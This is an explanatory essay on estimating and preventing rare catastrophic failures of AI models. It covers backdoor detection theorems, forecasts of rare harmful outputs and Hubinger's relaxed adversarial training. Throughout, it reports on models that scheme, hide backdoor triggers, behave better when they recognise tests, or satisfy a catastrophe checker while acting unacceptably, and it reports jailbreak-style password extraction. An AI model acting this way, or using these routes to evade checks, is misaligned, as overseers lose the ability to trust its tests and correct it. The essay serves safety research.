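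Detection methods that work on inserted backdoors may also fail on misbehaviour that arises naturally. Extracting memorised examples works only if the model memorised some, and natural misbehaviour need not involve any. Burden describes a follow-up by Anthropic in which a simple measurement of the model's activations reliably predicted whether a prompt would trigger the backdoor. He cautions that this result could be an artefact of how Anthropic inserted the backdoors, and that naturally deceptive models might behave differently. The backdoor experiments do show that a model can look safe on everything an adversary tries and still misbehave on a trigger, so passing adversarial training does not prove that a model is safe.

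### Theorems about hidden backdoors

Researchers have also asked whether a backdoor could be impossible to find in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about classifiers from an untrusted trainer. In both, anyone with the trainer's secret key can change the classifier's output on any input by altering that input slightly.

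The first theorem covers defenders who can only query the model. If secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient algorithm without the trainer's secret key can find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. An adversarial training loop that depends on queries would therefore never find a failure caused by the backdoor to train on. Further training by gradient descent may also fail to remove the backdoor.

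The second theorem holds even if the defender can see everything, including the parameters and the training data, but it applies only to particular training methods that build a classifier from randomly chosen features. A trainer using one of these methods can follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, tamper only with the random numbers, and produce a classifier that no efficient algorithm can tell from a clean one. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems, such as one related to finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices.

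If a training method that produced perfectly robust classifiers had an undetectable backdoor, somebody could use it to make a classifier that looked identical to a robust one but had a failing input near every ordinary input, which matters for robustness certificates. The theorems require a malicious trainer with a key, so they don't imply that ordinary training would hide failures this well by accident.

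Detection becomes easier when the defender has a suspicious input to examine. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function that gives a different output on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
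4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

Defence depends on the assumption that the trigger is drawn at random. If the attacker could pick the trigger, defence would be impossible, because nothing would distinguish inserting a backdoor from removing one. The RSA-2048 policy doesn't meet this assumption, because its trigger is fixed in advance.

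With unlimited computation, the defender's best chance of winning is 1 − Cεd, as long as that exceeds one half. C is a constant, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender learns from random samples what the function normally does, predicts its output on the suspicious input and compares the prediction with the actual output. The defender repeats this and takes a majority vote to make the result reliable.

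The networks that fail on at most one setting of twenty switches have a VC dimension of 1, and the failing network differs from a safe one on a fraction ε = 1/1,048,576 of inputs, so the defender almost always wins. A random sample would almost certainly contain only safe outputs, so the defender would predict "safe" for the input with all switches on, see a failure and flag it. A checker could read the harm score directly in this case, but comparing the output with the prediction would also work where nobody can judge an output on its own. The VC dimension of a large neural network may run into the billions, so the guarantee is useful there only when the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion.

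The answer changes when computation is limited. Christiano and colleagues proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, then an efficient defence exists for that class. Some classes, such as small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, are easier to defend than to learn, because the defender only has to check how deep in the tree the input ends up. But the class of all circuits of reasonable size has no efficient defence, assuming that one-way functions exist (which are easy to compute but hard to reverse) and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that only their behaviour is visible.

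*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows a limit on what an attacker can do through training data alone, when a backdoor's trigger condition enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Any procedure that installs the condition from labelled examples has, in effect, learned it from them, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and recover the condition. Poisoning therefore can't install a condition that no efficient algorithm can learn. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and unrecoverable for the defender.

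The theorem assumes that the defender can see the whole model and already has representative examples of the trigger. Kaneko treats getting those examples as a separate problem, but for rare catastrophes it is usually the main problem. The theorem also does not cover the RSA-2048 condition. Nobody could put a positive example in the training data, so a policy would have to arrive at the condition through its own planning.

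### Models that recognise tests

A policy may be able to recognise when it is in real use, a condition that an adversary can't fully reproduce. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, published relevant measurements of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, a form of safety training reduced deceptive behaviour in models such as o3 and o4-mini from around 13% to 0.4%.

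The models frequently wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. The researchers showed that this awareness caused them to scheme less, so part of the improvement may be limited to tests. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* adds that models often became more aware of evaluation, which can suppress visible scheming without changing the underlying aims.

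For those models and tests, the assumption that testing and use look alike was false. The study doesn't show how often the same models would scheme in ordinary use, where situations differ and may tempt them less. But its results mean that the 0.4% can't be used as 1 − p in the formula for clean tests, even before allowing for the difference in situations.

If a policy always behaves well when it recognises a test and never mistakes real use for one, only the tests it fails to recognise provide evidence about real use. If it recognises 90% of a billion tests, only 100 million count, and the estimated risk over ten million uses rises from about 1% to 9%. If it recognises 99%, the risk is 50%. If it recognises them all, even an unlimited number of clean tests provides no evidence about real use.

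Hubinger suggested deploying a policy only in situations that it considers likely to be training, or training it to ignore the differences between training and deployment. Both approaches require a reliable way to read what the policy believes about its situation. The researchers at Apollo and OpenAI relied heavily on the models' written reasoning for this, and they warned that training methods that make this reasoning less transparent could make monitoring far harder.

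## Forecasting rare failures from sampled behaviour

A million clean tests rule out only failure rates above about three in a million. Developers can learn more from the same tests if they also record how close each input came to causing a failure. A language model normally picks each word at random, using probabilities it computes. It may refuse a dangerous request in every test and still give the forbidden answer a probability of one in a thousand on one prompt and one in a billion on another. Both prompts count as passes, but the first is much closer to a failure. If the highest probability of a forbidden answer climbs steadily as testers try more prompts, they can estimate what it will be after a million prompts.

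Suppose each input gets a continuous risk score, and the policy fails when the score is above 4.5. In testing, scores above 1 occur once in 100 inputs and scores above 2 once in 1,000. Each extra point therefore makes a score ten times rarer. Let S(τ) be the survival probability, the share of inputs with a score above τ. The two observations lie on the line

log₁₀ S(τ) = −1 − τ.

If the line continues, scores above 5 occur once in a million inputs. Scores above 4.5, which count as failures, occur about 3.2 times in a million, so ten million uses would produce about 32 failures. Taken alone, 1,000 tests without a failure are compatible with as many as 30,000 failures over the same ten million uses.

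The forecast is very sensitive to the slope. If the score exceeded once in 1,000 inputs were 1.8 instead of 2, the line would predict about 4 failures, and if it were 2.2, about 120.

### Fitting a line to the largest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned this idea into a procedure for language models:

1. For each of m test prompts, measure the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a randomly sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour.
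2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), with natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million becomes −2.63, 1% becomes −1.53 and 90% becomes 2.25.
3. Take the ten highest scores and give the i-th highest a survival probability of i/m. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, by least squares.
4. Extend the line to a survival probability of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment. The forecast for the highest score is Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability of exp(−exp(−Q)).

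The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel pattern, in which log survival is roughly linear far enough into the tail. They chose it by loose analogy with the scaling laws of language-model training, so the support for it is mainly empirical.

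They used the line to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one response is bad when the model answers each prompt once, and it can be high even if each prompt looks safe on its own. For example, if each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad response, the chance of at least one bad response is 63%.

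### How accurate the forecasts were

To study misuse, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which takes a single pass through the model. They also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model).

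The test sets had 100 to 1,000 prompts, and most forecasts were for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For comparison, the researchers also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The errors below are geometric averages, so a factor of 10 means forecasts were typically ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Normal distribution fitted to all scores |
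|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

The line did better throughout, because the bulk of the scores is a poor guide to the extremes. But its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 47, which is large. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of worst-query misuse risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the factor of 47 is an average over the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts were clearly better than forecasts from 100.

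The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The line was too low in 34% of the misuse forecasts, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

Whether a model produces a fixed sentence is a poor measure of whether it gives harmful help in general, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment. They sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere in each response. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5. When no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but some deployment prompt did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

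The forecasts can also help testers decide how to spend their budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between generating many attack prompts with a cheap model and fewer with an expensive one. This led to the better option 63% of the time, against 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the figure for the forecasts was 79%.

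None of these tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, whereas popular models receive billions of prompts a day. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledged that this would not hold with real attackers, who adapt to the model.

### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum broke the forecast error into parts. For the highest score in a deployment of N inputs, forecast from M test inputs,

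forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder.

The rank term exists even when the tail is perfectly straight. Chance variation among the top ten scores tends to make the fitted line too shallow, so the forecast climbs too fast. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the average size of this effect and confirmed it with a million simulated trials per setting. When the deployment is 100 times as large as the test set, the forecast on average matches what one should expect from a deployment 4.6 times the actual size. For a ratio of 1,000, the factor is 9.6. The method therefore usually over-predicts, which is safer than under-predicting and fits the pattern that Jones and colleagues observed.

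The curvature term appears when the true tail is curved. The forecast is too high if high scores become rarer faster than the fitted line implies, and too low if they do so more slowly. Fitting more than ten scores reduces the rank term but increases the curvature term, because the line has to fit a longer section of the curved tail.

The occupancy term is the dangerous one. Suppose a rare kind of input, making up a fraction ε of the total, produces much higher scores than the rest. The test set misses it and the deployment includes it with probability

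(1 − ε)ᴹ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ].

For ε = 1 in 10,000, a thousand tests and a million uses, this is about 90%. The fitted line then describes only the ordinary inputs, and the forecast can be far too low. Correcting the line can't help, because the ten scores would look the same if the rare kind of input didn't exist.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecasts on a large collection of real chatbot conversations, extrapolating from 5,000 conversations to 50,000. Forecasts were too high on average for response length, toxicity, the probability of an offensive first word and the average improbability of each word. They were too low for the total improbability of a response. The tails of real score distributions evidently vary a lot, so a method that works for one score may fail for another.

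### Training a model to fail predictably

If the shape of the tail depends on the model, training can change it. Schwarzer and Niekum proposed a forecastability loss, which penalises the gap between forecast and actual scores:

L(θ) = Σ_j w_j ( forecast_j − actual_j )².

Here j indexes the highest scores in a simulated deployment set, beyond the range of the test set. The weights w_j give each order of magnitude of deployment size equal importance.

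Minimising this loss alone often made models predictable by making them worse. Since the forecast usually starts too high, the easiest way to close the gap is to raise the actual scores. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked every part of the gradient that would increase the risk on any input. They also redivided the inputs into test and deployment sets at every step, because with a fixed division the model learned to raise its scores only on the test inputs.

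They tried the loss in two settings where a test set would usually miss the worst inputs:

- Password game: the system prompt gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, a one-token password and told it never to reveal it. The risk was the probability that the model's next token would be the password. Most of the prompts were moderately difficult jailbreaks, but 0.32% ended in a string found by gradient-guided token search. Each test set had 44 prompts and each deployment set 891.
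- Gridworld: a policy had to reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid within ten steps. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% were full of them. The risk was the policy's exact regret. Each test set had 96 layouts and each deployment set 1,920, so the trap layouts were usually absent from the former and present about three times in the latter.

The researchers compared their method with direct training, which lowers the risk on the same inputs. They also tried calibration, a linear correction to the forecast that leaves the model unchanged.

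| Improvement over the original model | Password: forecastability loss | Password: direct training | Gridworld: forecastability loss | Gridworld: direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared forecast error | about 60 times lower | less than 20 times lower | 14 times lower | 15 times lower |
| Squared forecast error after calibration | about 75 times lower | less than 20 times lower | 52 times lower | 26 times lower |
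| Worst-case risk | about 40 orders of magnitude lower | about the same reduction | 3.5 times lower | 2.6 times lower |

In the password game, the forecastability loss also changed the model's ordinary behaviour less than a hundredth as much as direct training did. The fall in risk is less impressive than it looks because the score covers only the next token, so a model could still spell the password out or give a hint.

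The gain in accuracy was much smaller in a larger model, Qwen3-8B. In three runs, the squared error fell by a factor of only about 1.4, mainly because it started lower. Schwarzer and Niekum used different passwords and layouts for the final evaluation, but the same kinds of rare input appeared in training, so their results don't show that the method would help with a failure mode that nobody had thought to include.

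### Sampling the same prompt many times

All these forecasts depend on elicitation probabilities, which require a lot of compute to measure when the bad response could take many forms. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much harmful behaviour checking a single response can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 responses to each request.

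| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always takes the likeliest token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the responses, and Angell and colleagues acknowledged that such judges make mistakes. At this scale, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses would flag at least one response to 63% of requests, even if the model were perfectly safe.

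To avoid sampling thousands of responses per prompt, they used importance sampling, which Uesato and colleagues had applied to starting states. Here the tester samples responses from an unsafe version of the model, then weights each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it:

estimated risk = (1/k) Σ [ p_original(response) / p_unsafe(response) ] × harmful,

where k is the number of responses and "harmful" is 1 or 0. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version half the time. Out of 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful, each with an average weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is 250 / 5,000 / 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, a tester would have only a 5% chance of seeing even one harmful answer.

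For the harmful requests, Angell and colleagues made the unsafe version by partly removing the direction in the model's hidden activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Harmful answers stay rare if too little is removed, and removing too much makes the weights erratic because it produces answers the original model would hardly ever give. They used a tenth of the requests to choose how much to remove, how far to mix the unsafe version with the original, and at what point in a response to switch back to the original.

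The resulting estimates generally matched brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination (made-up facts), and helped most where the behaviour was rarest. For probabilities far below one in 10,000, however, the brute-force figures are too noisy to check the estimates against. One published estimate is 5 × 10⁻¹², which nobody could confirm by sampling.

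Rewording a request could greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, without trying to trick the target. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the same request is low-risk in other wordings.

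They then used estimates for 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but this test was much easier than Jones and colleagues' test because the second group was only about twice the size of the first, and paraphrases of the same request could appear in both.

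Importance sampling needs access to the model's weights, and the unsafe version has to produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If it rarely produces one of those kinds, a limited sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum raised the related objection that building a good sampler generally requires the knowledge of failures that the sampler is supposed to provide.

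### When the scores have no slope

On the twenty-switch network, every input that doesn't cause failure has a harm score of −1. The top ten scores in a test with no failures are therefore all equal, so the least-squares formula for the slope divides zero by zero and gives no line to extrapolate.

Happening to include the failing input in the test doesn't help much. In a sample of 10,000, the top ten scores would be one score of 4 and nine of −1. The fitted line predicts a failure about once in 2,600 inputs, roughly 400 times too often, and its slope depends entirely on the one failure already found.

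The outcome is different for the earlier variant, whose harm score, the number of switches on minus 19.5, rises with every switch. At least 15 switches are on in about 2% of random inputs, and at least 17 in about 0.13%. A line through these two points predicts that all twenty will be on in about one in 50,000 inputs. This overestimates the true rate by a factor of about 20, because the true tail bends downwards, but it would still have warned a developer who had never seen a failure.

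A backdoored language model can resemble the first network. If it responds to prompts without the trigger exactly as a clean model does, the two models will have the same elicitation probabilities on those prompts and therefore the same forecast.

### What a failure rate leaves undone

A forecast of 32 failures in ten million uses might persuade a developer to delay a release, but it doesn't identify the inputs that will cause those failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes the method of Jones and colleagues as suited to anticipating when rare failures will emerge at scale, and its own as giving precise estimates for individual events. Neither kind of estimate makes the policy safer until developers change the training in response.

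Developers can start with the highest-scoring test prompts and train the model to refuse them more firmly, even if it has never failed on them. Ordinary adversarial training would not do this, because it uses only observed failures. But the extra training may lower the risk only on those prompts and similar ones.

A more ambitious approach is to train directly against an estimate of the total failure probability, which Wu and Hilton (2024) describe in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* as a generalisation of adversarial training. In principle, this could reduce failures on inputs that no adversary has found, provided the estimate reflects them. An estimate from a line through the top ten scores does not reflect failures that belong to a rare mode missing from the sample, and on the twenty-switch network it gives no gradient. Wu and Hilton argue that stronger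 guarantees about the worst case will require new methods of estimating low probabilities.

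## Adversaries that describe situations instead of producing inputs

Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe a situation instead of producing a concrete input. The description is called a pseudo-input. For example, the adversary could propose "an input that contains the prime factors of RSA-2048", even though nobody can yet write down such an input. An overseer then judges whether the policy would act unacceptably in that situation, and developers penalise the policy if it would. Relaxed adversarial training is named after this relaxation of the adversary's task. Pseudo-inputs are also meant for future situations that nobody can predict in enough detail to simulate.

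The overseer can't run the policy on a description, so it has to work out the answer from what it knows about the policy. In the RSA-2048 case, it might find the part of the policy that checks for the factors and see that a match leads to harm, without knowing the factors itself.

### Fair and unfair descriptions

Christiano set two requirements for pseudo-inputs, which Hubinger quotes in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*:

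- It is still easy enough for a policy never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input.
- If the policy does behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary can easily find one.

Allowing more kinds of description makes the second requirement easier to meet and the first one harder. Christiano would accept "an input that contains X", but not a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone.

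A repaired version of the twenty-switch network shows the difference. If the hidden unit subtracts 20 instead of 19, then

h = max(0, number of switches on − 20),

which is 0 for every input. The harm score is always −1, and the network never fails. Now suppose the adversary offers "an input on which the harm score is above 0". Anyone who takes this description as given must conclude that the repaired network fails there, even though no such input exists. The original network gets the same verdict, so the penalty can't steer training towards the repair. "An input with switches 1 to 10 on" describes only the input. In that situation the original network can fail and the repaired one can't.

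Even a description that mentions only the input can be unfair. If the adversary describes "an input with 21 switches on", the repaired network's formula gives h = 1 and a harm score of 4. An overseer who reasoned from the formula alone would penalise a safe network for a situation that can't occur.

### A penalty weighted by probability

Hubinger's formal version starts with the policy M and an overseer Amp(M), an amplified version of M. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines amplification as a human answering a question with access to the model. The human might split a hard question into easier ones, put those to M and combine the answers. M can stand in for the human on a fixed fraction of questions, or on those where it is confident.

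The first version of the penalty takes two questions:

1. Developers ask Amp(M) for a pseudo-input α on which M is particularly likely to recommend an unacceptable action.
2. They ask Amp(M) whether M is unacceptable on α. The penalty is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.

Amp(M) therefore acts as both adversary and checker. This version works only if developers can rule out unfair descriptions in advance, which Hubinger thought might be unnatural to do. It also gives a far-fetched situation the same weight as a likely one. The second version replaces the yes-or-no answer with two probabilities:

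penalty = P( x fits α ) × P( M acts unacceptably on x, given that x fits α ), with x from the deployment distribution.

Amp(M) estimates both probabilities. If some unacceptable actions are much worse than others, developers can replace the second probability with expected harm.

For the original twenty-switch network, with each switch on or off with equal chance, different descriptions give these values:

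| Description | Chance that an input fits | Chance of failure if it fits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any input | 1 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/1,048,576 |
| Switches 1 to 10 are on | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,048,576 |
| All twenty switches are on | 1/1,048,576 | 1 | 1/1,048,576 |
| The harm score is above 0 | 1/1,048,576 | 1 | 1/1,048,576 |
| Exactly nineteen switches are on | 20/1,048,576 | 0 | 0 |

Developers no longer need to ban "the harm score is above 0" or "21 switches are on". On the repaired network, no input fits either description, so the penalty for each is zero.

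The product is the probability that an input both fits the description and causes failure, so it never exceeds the true failure rate. It is lower when some failures lie outside the description. Suppose another network fails only when all twenty switches are on or all twenty are off. Its failure rate is 2 in 1,048,576, but the product for "switches 1 to 10 are on" is only half that. If a policy has a thousand separate, equally likely triggers, a description that covers only one of them gives a thousandth of the true rate.

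Hubinger wrote that the product is exact only if some description matches the unacceptable inputs perfectly. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the description only has to include all of them, as "any input" always does. With perfect probabilities, the adversary could therefore answer "any input" every time and contribute nothing. Descriptions are useful because some probabilities are much easier to estimate than others. An overseer who runs the original network on 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. If switches 1 to 10 are held on and the others are random, 10,000 runs produce about ten failures, and the chance of seeing none is below 1 in 10,000. The overseer can then multiply the observed failure rate by 1/1,024, the chance that a random input has those ten switches on, which can be calculated without testing.

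The estimate also depends on what the overseer knows about deployment. If each switch is on 90% of the time in real use, both factors are about 0.35 and the penalty is about 12%. An overseer who assumed each switch was equally likely to be on or off would set the penalty about 127,000 times too low.

For some descriptions, it is not obvious what a probability means. Whether any file has a SHA-512 fingerprint of all zeros, for example, is a mathematical fact. Hubinger suggested asking the overseer to price a contract instead. The contract pays one dollar if A and B are both true, and refunds the buyer in full if B is false. The price at which the buyer expects to break even serves as the probability of A given B.

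### How much work moves to the overseer

Christiano thought the most fundamental obstacle was building a good adversary. Hubinger's penalty moves much of that difficulty to the overseer, who estimates the probabilities. If the adversary offers the description "an input on which M is unacceptable", the second factor is 1 and the first is the failure rate that developers wanted to know, which the overseer must estimate without any help from the adversary. At the other extreme, the adversary finds a description so specific that the overseer has little left to judge.

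Hubinger considered dropping the adversary and asking the overseer for the failure rate directly, but gave two reasons to keep it. Developers can require descriptions in an easily checked form, and they can train the adversary on its own reward, the second factor. But rewarding that factor alone would favour descriptions that presuppose the failure, since these always score 1, so developers would still have to restrict the descriptions.

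Developers could also make the adversary a separate system. Hubinger imagined a theorem prover that searches for the most probable assumption α for which it can prove "if α is true, then M acts unacceptably on some input". Developers would then need a guarantee that the prover is safe, which might be easier to get if its training data were too limited for it to learn complicated deception.

Another commenter worried that the adversary has a harder job than the policy, because the adversary must propose the dangerous situation in advance, whereas the policy only has to recognise it when it arises. After a conversation with Hubinger, the commenter replied that a policy that plans to misbehave under a particular condition already represents that condition in some form, so an adversary that can read the policy's internal workings can copy it. The commenter also noted that a policy might have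 no such plan now but form one later, once it has more information or more time to think, so there may be no plan for the adversary to read. Hubinger called this suboptimality alignment, since the policy behaves well only because of a gap in its reasoning.

### Overseeing a policy with its own help

Since the overseer is a human working with M, a misaligned M might give misleading answers about itself. Hubinger called this the recursion problem. He distinguished it from the oversight problem of how an overseer who behaves acceptably can correct a policy that doesn't.

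His answer to the recursion problem is that the guarantee needs to hold only for the policies that training passes through. Developers could build the overseer from an older version of the policy that they already trust. Suppose training takes at least r steps to produce a version that could deceive an overseer built from version i. At step i + r − 1, developers use that overseer to search the versions since i for the point where unacceptable behaviour first appeared, then retrain from just before it. A binary search, which halves the range each time, needs about ten inspections for a thousand versions.

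If developers overestimate r, the newest version may already be able to deceive the overseer. The search can also miss behaviour that comes and goes, as a backdoor did in some of the Llama experiments.

### The four oversight conditions

Let ε be the highest probability of unacceptable behaviour in deployment that developers will tolerate. Hubinger divided the oversight problem into four conditions:

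1. If the overseer estimates that a policy's probability of unacceptable behaviour is below ε, then it really is below ε.
2. For any policy whose probability is above ε, some description would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find such a description without too much difficulty.
4. Developers can find, without too much difficulty, a good policy that the overseer is confident is below ε.

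The first condition is demanding because the overseer needs accurate probabilities for situations it can't sample. Hubinger argued that this might still be feasible. A condition that M neither knows about nor can test shouldn't affect whether M misbehaves, so the overseer can ignore it. Amp(M) should also know about any condition that M knows about.

This argument works better for deliberate harm than for incompetence. KataGo's evaluation of its vulnerable rings of stones would have been as confidently wrong as its play. Hubinger counts honest mistakes as acceptable, so KataGo is not a direct counterexample, but developers would need another safeguard if such a mistake could kill people.

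The second and third conditions are easier to meet if the overseer is suspicious by default, because it doesn't have to prove that a policy is bad and the adversary can object to anything it can't rule out. But this suspicion makes the fourth condition harder to meet. Suppose ε is one in a million and the overseer gives any policy it can't understand a 1% chance of behaving unacceptably. It correctly rejects the bad policies, but it also rejects every good policy it can't understand, so the penalty doesn't steer training towards these good policies rather than the bad ones.

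The two versions of the twenty-switch network show how to avoid this problem. They differ only in whether the hidden unit subtracts 19 or 20, and random tests would rarely tell them apart. An overseer who can read that number knows immediately which network is safe. To use this approach on a large network, an overseer would need to be able to understand it in a similar way.

For this reason Hubinger considered the fourth condition the most critical and concluded that the scheme depends on transparency, the ability to read a model's internal workings. If no suitable method exists, he wrote, the approach "seems to have little chance of working". The overseer has to know more about M than M itself does, at least on questions that matter for oversight. In particular, it must be able to tell:

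- what M knows about the world, including knowledge that its answers don't reveal
- which factors most affect its decisions
- what it would do in situations that nobody can construct
- what it is trying to achieve, if it searches over possible plans.

Hubinger listed three ways to get this information. Developers can inspect the finished model, reward transparency during training, or choose an architecture that is easier to read. He expected to need some combination of them.

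He also sketched a design in which the model's knowledge, search procedure and objective are separate, so that the overseer could check the objective directly. One commenter doubted that intelligent systems would generally have such cleanly separated parts. Another design would avoid objectives by training a model only to predict. But to predict a company's share price on the day of a product launch, such a model might have to work out whether the engineers could solve a technical problem, which could require searching for solutions.

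Two further cases would be difficult even for a good overseer. A policy may train or select other policies, and an overseer who has checked the original policy still has to ensure that the new ones are safe. A policy may also contain its own model of what the overseer considers unacceptable. This could help it behave well or help it choose moments when the overseer wouldn't object. Hubinger thought records of how the policy acquired this model would help distinguish these two uses.

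The case for transparency is convincing, but it gives the adversary a smaller role. An overseer who can meet all four conditions may be able to check for a safe property directly, without considering any particular situation. A commenter reports that Hubinger came to prefer this version, in which the overseer inspects the model for something like myopia and doesn't use pseudo-inputs. Descriptions would then mainly help specify what transparency tools must reveal, such as the policy's response to an input that nobody can produce.

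### Faults in the catastrophe checker

Even if a policy is perfectly transparent, somebody still has to decide which actions are unacceptable. The Alignment Research Center assumed that there is a checker with a reasonable chance of catching every kind of catastrophe, and a useful policy that almost never sets it off, but acknowledged that nobody knew how to build such a checker. The center's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI system to examine the actions of a stronger one.

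A checker that misses most catastrophes can still be useful. Suppose a deceptive policy acts catastrophically once in a million actions and the checker detects one in a thousand of those catastrophes. It then flags one action in a billion. If the checker never flags a benign policy's actions, a method that could estimate such small probabilities would still distinguish the two policies. But if the checker can never detect a certain type of catastrophe, a policy that can identify that type can cause it while looking exactly like a benign policy to the checker.

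The checker might also flag some harmless actions, just as image classifiers make confident mistakes on slightly altered pictures. If it wrongly flags ten in a billion actions from each policy, its totals are eleven in a billion for the deceptive policy and ten for the benign one. A modest error in either estimate would hide the difference. A stricter checker misses fewer catastrophes but raises more false alarms. Redwood Research's strict injury filter, for example, rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets.

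People may also be unable to judge the situations an adversary describes. One commenter on *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* observed that the scheme seems to require humans to make all their value judgements before deployment, including judgements about future worlds they may not understand even with powerful assistance. The commenter suggested counting behaviour as acceptable only if it stays responsive to later human feedback.

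Training can also teach the policy to satisfy the checker without behaving acceptably. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* argues that when an overseer's feedback trains the main system, exploiting the overseer becomes part of the training objective. The policy can learn to do this without intending to deceive, because gradient descent may find parameters that produce behaviour the checker wrongly approves.

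A commenter put the same worry to Hubinger, who agreed that it was one of the main concerns. He replied that the checker only has to work before the policy becomes deceptive. Until then, he said, the problem is ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits the training signal too closely, and he thought this was solvable. He hoped that the overseer could enforce a condition that is easy to verify and rules out deception, such as myopia. This plan depends on training enforcing the condition before deception starts, and it helps little if an overfitted policy looks myopic but isn't.

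### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to keep the overseer stronger than the policy. In the 2020 overview, Hubinger considered a set-up in which M learns to imitate Amp(M), so that the overseer is always at least as capable as the systems M has learned to imitate. M could still become more capable than those systems by finding more compact ways to do the same work. Even a stronger overseer might fail to detect deception if hiding it is easier than finding it.

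The overview also compares two ways to use the overseer's verdict:

- Intermittent oversight: the overseer inspects the policy from time to time, and the verdict plays no part in the loss. The policy could become deceptive between inspections and hide it from the next one.
- Relaxed adversarial training: the policy trains continuously to lower the overseer's estimate of catastrophe. This could steer it away from deception before it starts, but could also produce a policy with obscure internal workings that passes only because training optimised it to pass.

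Relaxed adversarial training may take much more of the overseer's time, but it also makes a policy more likely to pass the check. Which approach takes less work overall depends on whether training against the verdict makes policies easier or harder to understand, which Hubinger left open. He thought that a policy that instead learns to maximise the human overseer's approval might have a greater incentive to fool them.

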